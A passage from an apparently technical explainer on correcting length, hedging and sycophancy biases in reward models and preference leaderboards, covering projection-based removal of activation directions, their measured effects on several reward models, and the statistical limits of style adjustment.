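The method assumes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, that the true difference in quality between two responses averages zero whatever their lengths. Where longer answers are better on average, the correction removes some of the reward for quality along with the length bias. The gains on RewardBench suggest that this does less harm than the bias on those pairs, but a similar correction by Shinoda and colleagues overshot on one reward model.

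Huang and colleagues also used corrected rewards to choose training pairs for DPO. Compared with uncorrected rewards, this raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 for Gemma 2 9B. But that measure is based on an assumption about length similar to the method's own, so it is bound to favor the method. Better evidence comes from eight ordinary benchmarks, where DPO lowered scores less with the corrected rewards.

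### Removing a direction from the activations

Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers h, its final activations. Fein and colleagues remove a feature at that point. They take responses with the feature and responses without it, average the activations of each group, and scale the difference to length one:

p = normalize(mean h with the feature − mean h without it).

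They then subtract the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p.

The strength α is 1 in nearly all the tests. To remove several features, the method first makes their directions perpendicular and then subtracts the part along each. If the final layer is a weighted sum with weights w, the score changes by −α(p · h)(w · p). The correction therefore subtracts a penalty computed from the model's own activations, and nobody has to choose a formula for how length affects the reward.

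For length, one group contained padded correct solutions to arithmetic problems, and the other contained concise correct solutions to the same problems. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins (%) | Verbose correct answer wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
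| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |

The same procedure worked on a model that favoured long answers and on four that penalized them, although it had little effect on Skywork's Llama model. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell to roughly chance.

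The correction worked even better for hedging. Before it, a hedge on the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, it changed no model's accuracy by more than four points in either direction. The models also began to score hedges more sensibly. On academic questions, Skywork's Llama model had preferred the plain version of the correct answer nearly every time. After the correction, it did so in 65.4% of cases when it could identify that answer and in 33.7% when it couldn't.

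Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly after the length correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction. Of the four newer models, the AllenAI model lost the most, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals, but they allow for a drop of five points, which is about the spread of the top five models on the leaderboard.

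A direction learned on arithmetic can also be wrong for other tasks. On RewardBench 2, the length correction raised the AllenAI model's correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44, because it restores the points long answers had lost. This is right for padded arithmetic answers, but in chat it could strengthen a bias towards long answers if the model already has one.

The method failed on sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement with the user made the AllenAI model adopt wrong suggestions more often on multiple-choice arithmetic, 88.7% of the time instead of 75.6%. Skywork's Qwen 8B model adopted fewer wrong suggestions on one set of reasoning questions, 16.0% instead of 36.5%. But on questions it got wrong by itself, it accepted a correct suggestion only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence about the answer, and the activations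 don't seem to represent agreeing with a user separately from recognizing that the user is right.

A separate test supports this reading. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect each feature from the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. For length in the AllenAI model, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so a single direction held nearly all the information. In the smallest Skywork model, the second classifier for length still scored 0.77. For sycophancy, even the first classifier scored only between 0.49 and 0.77, so there was no clean direction to remove.

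### Where adjustment falls short of design

All these corrections work only on features that somebody has named and can measure or demonstrate. Arena later extended Chatbot Arena's style control to sentiment, and warns that positive sentiment may be correlated with better answers. Each new feature needs its own correction. Removing a direction needs no formula for the feature, but it does need a small set of counterfactual pairs with and without it. For hedging, Fein and colleagues used about 500 to 1,200 questions per source. By contrast, drawing both responses in a pair from the same generator keeps the label from depending on which generator wrote the response, even through habits that nobody has noticed.

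The correction also has to allow for style effects that vary with answer length and task. In the French data, a one-standard-deviation difference in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones, so a single weight for length is wrong for both groups. Code blocks seemed to make no difference overall when only formatting was controlled. When a rough keyword classifier separated requests by task, however, code blocks raised the odds by 13.1% on coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing requests. Matching responses by length avoids the need to estimate length's effect, but it discards pairs that a regression would keep.

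Adjustment also needs cases where style and quality disagree. In the worked example, A gave the shorter response in only 100 votes, and the 95% interval for the adjusted win rate runs from about 62% to 71%. With ten such votes, it would run from about 52% to 79%. With none, the regression could not separate the rating from the weight on length, but software that penalizes large weights, as most does, would still report a number. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model has written enough long and short answers, and they suspect that some of their own length-controlled results are wrong for this reason.

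They suggest prompting the model for shorter or longer answers when one kind is missing. A builder with an old dataset can do the same and collect votes on only those pairs. In the example with ten votes, 90 more votes of the right kind would narrow the interval to 62–71%, while another thousand votes on pairs where A's response is longer would barely change it.
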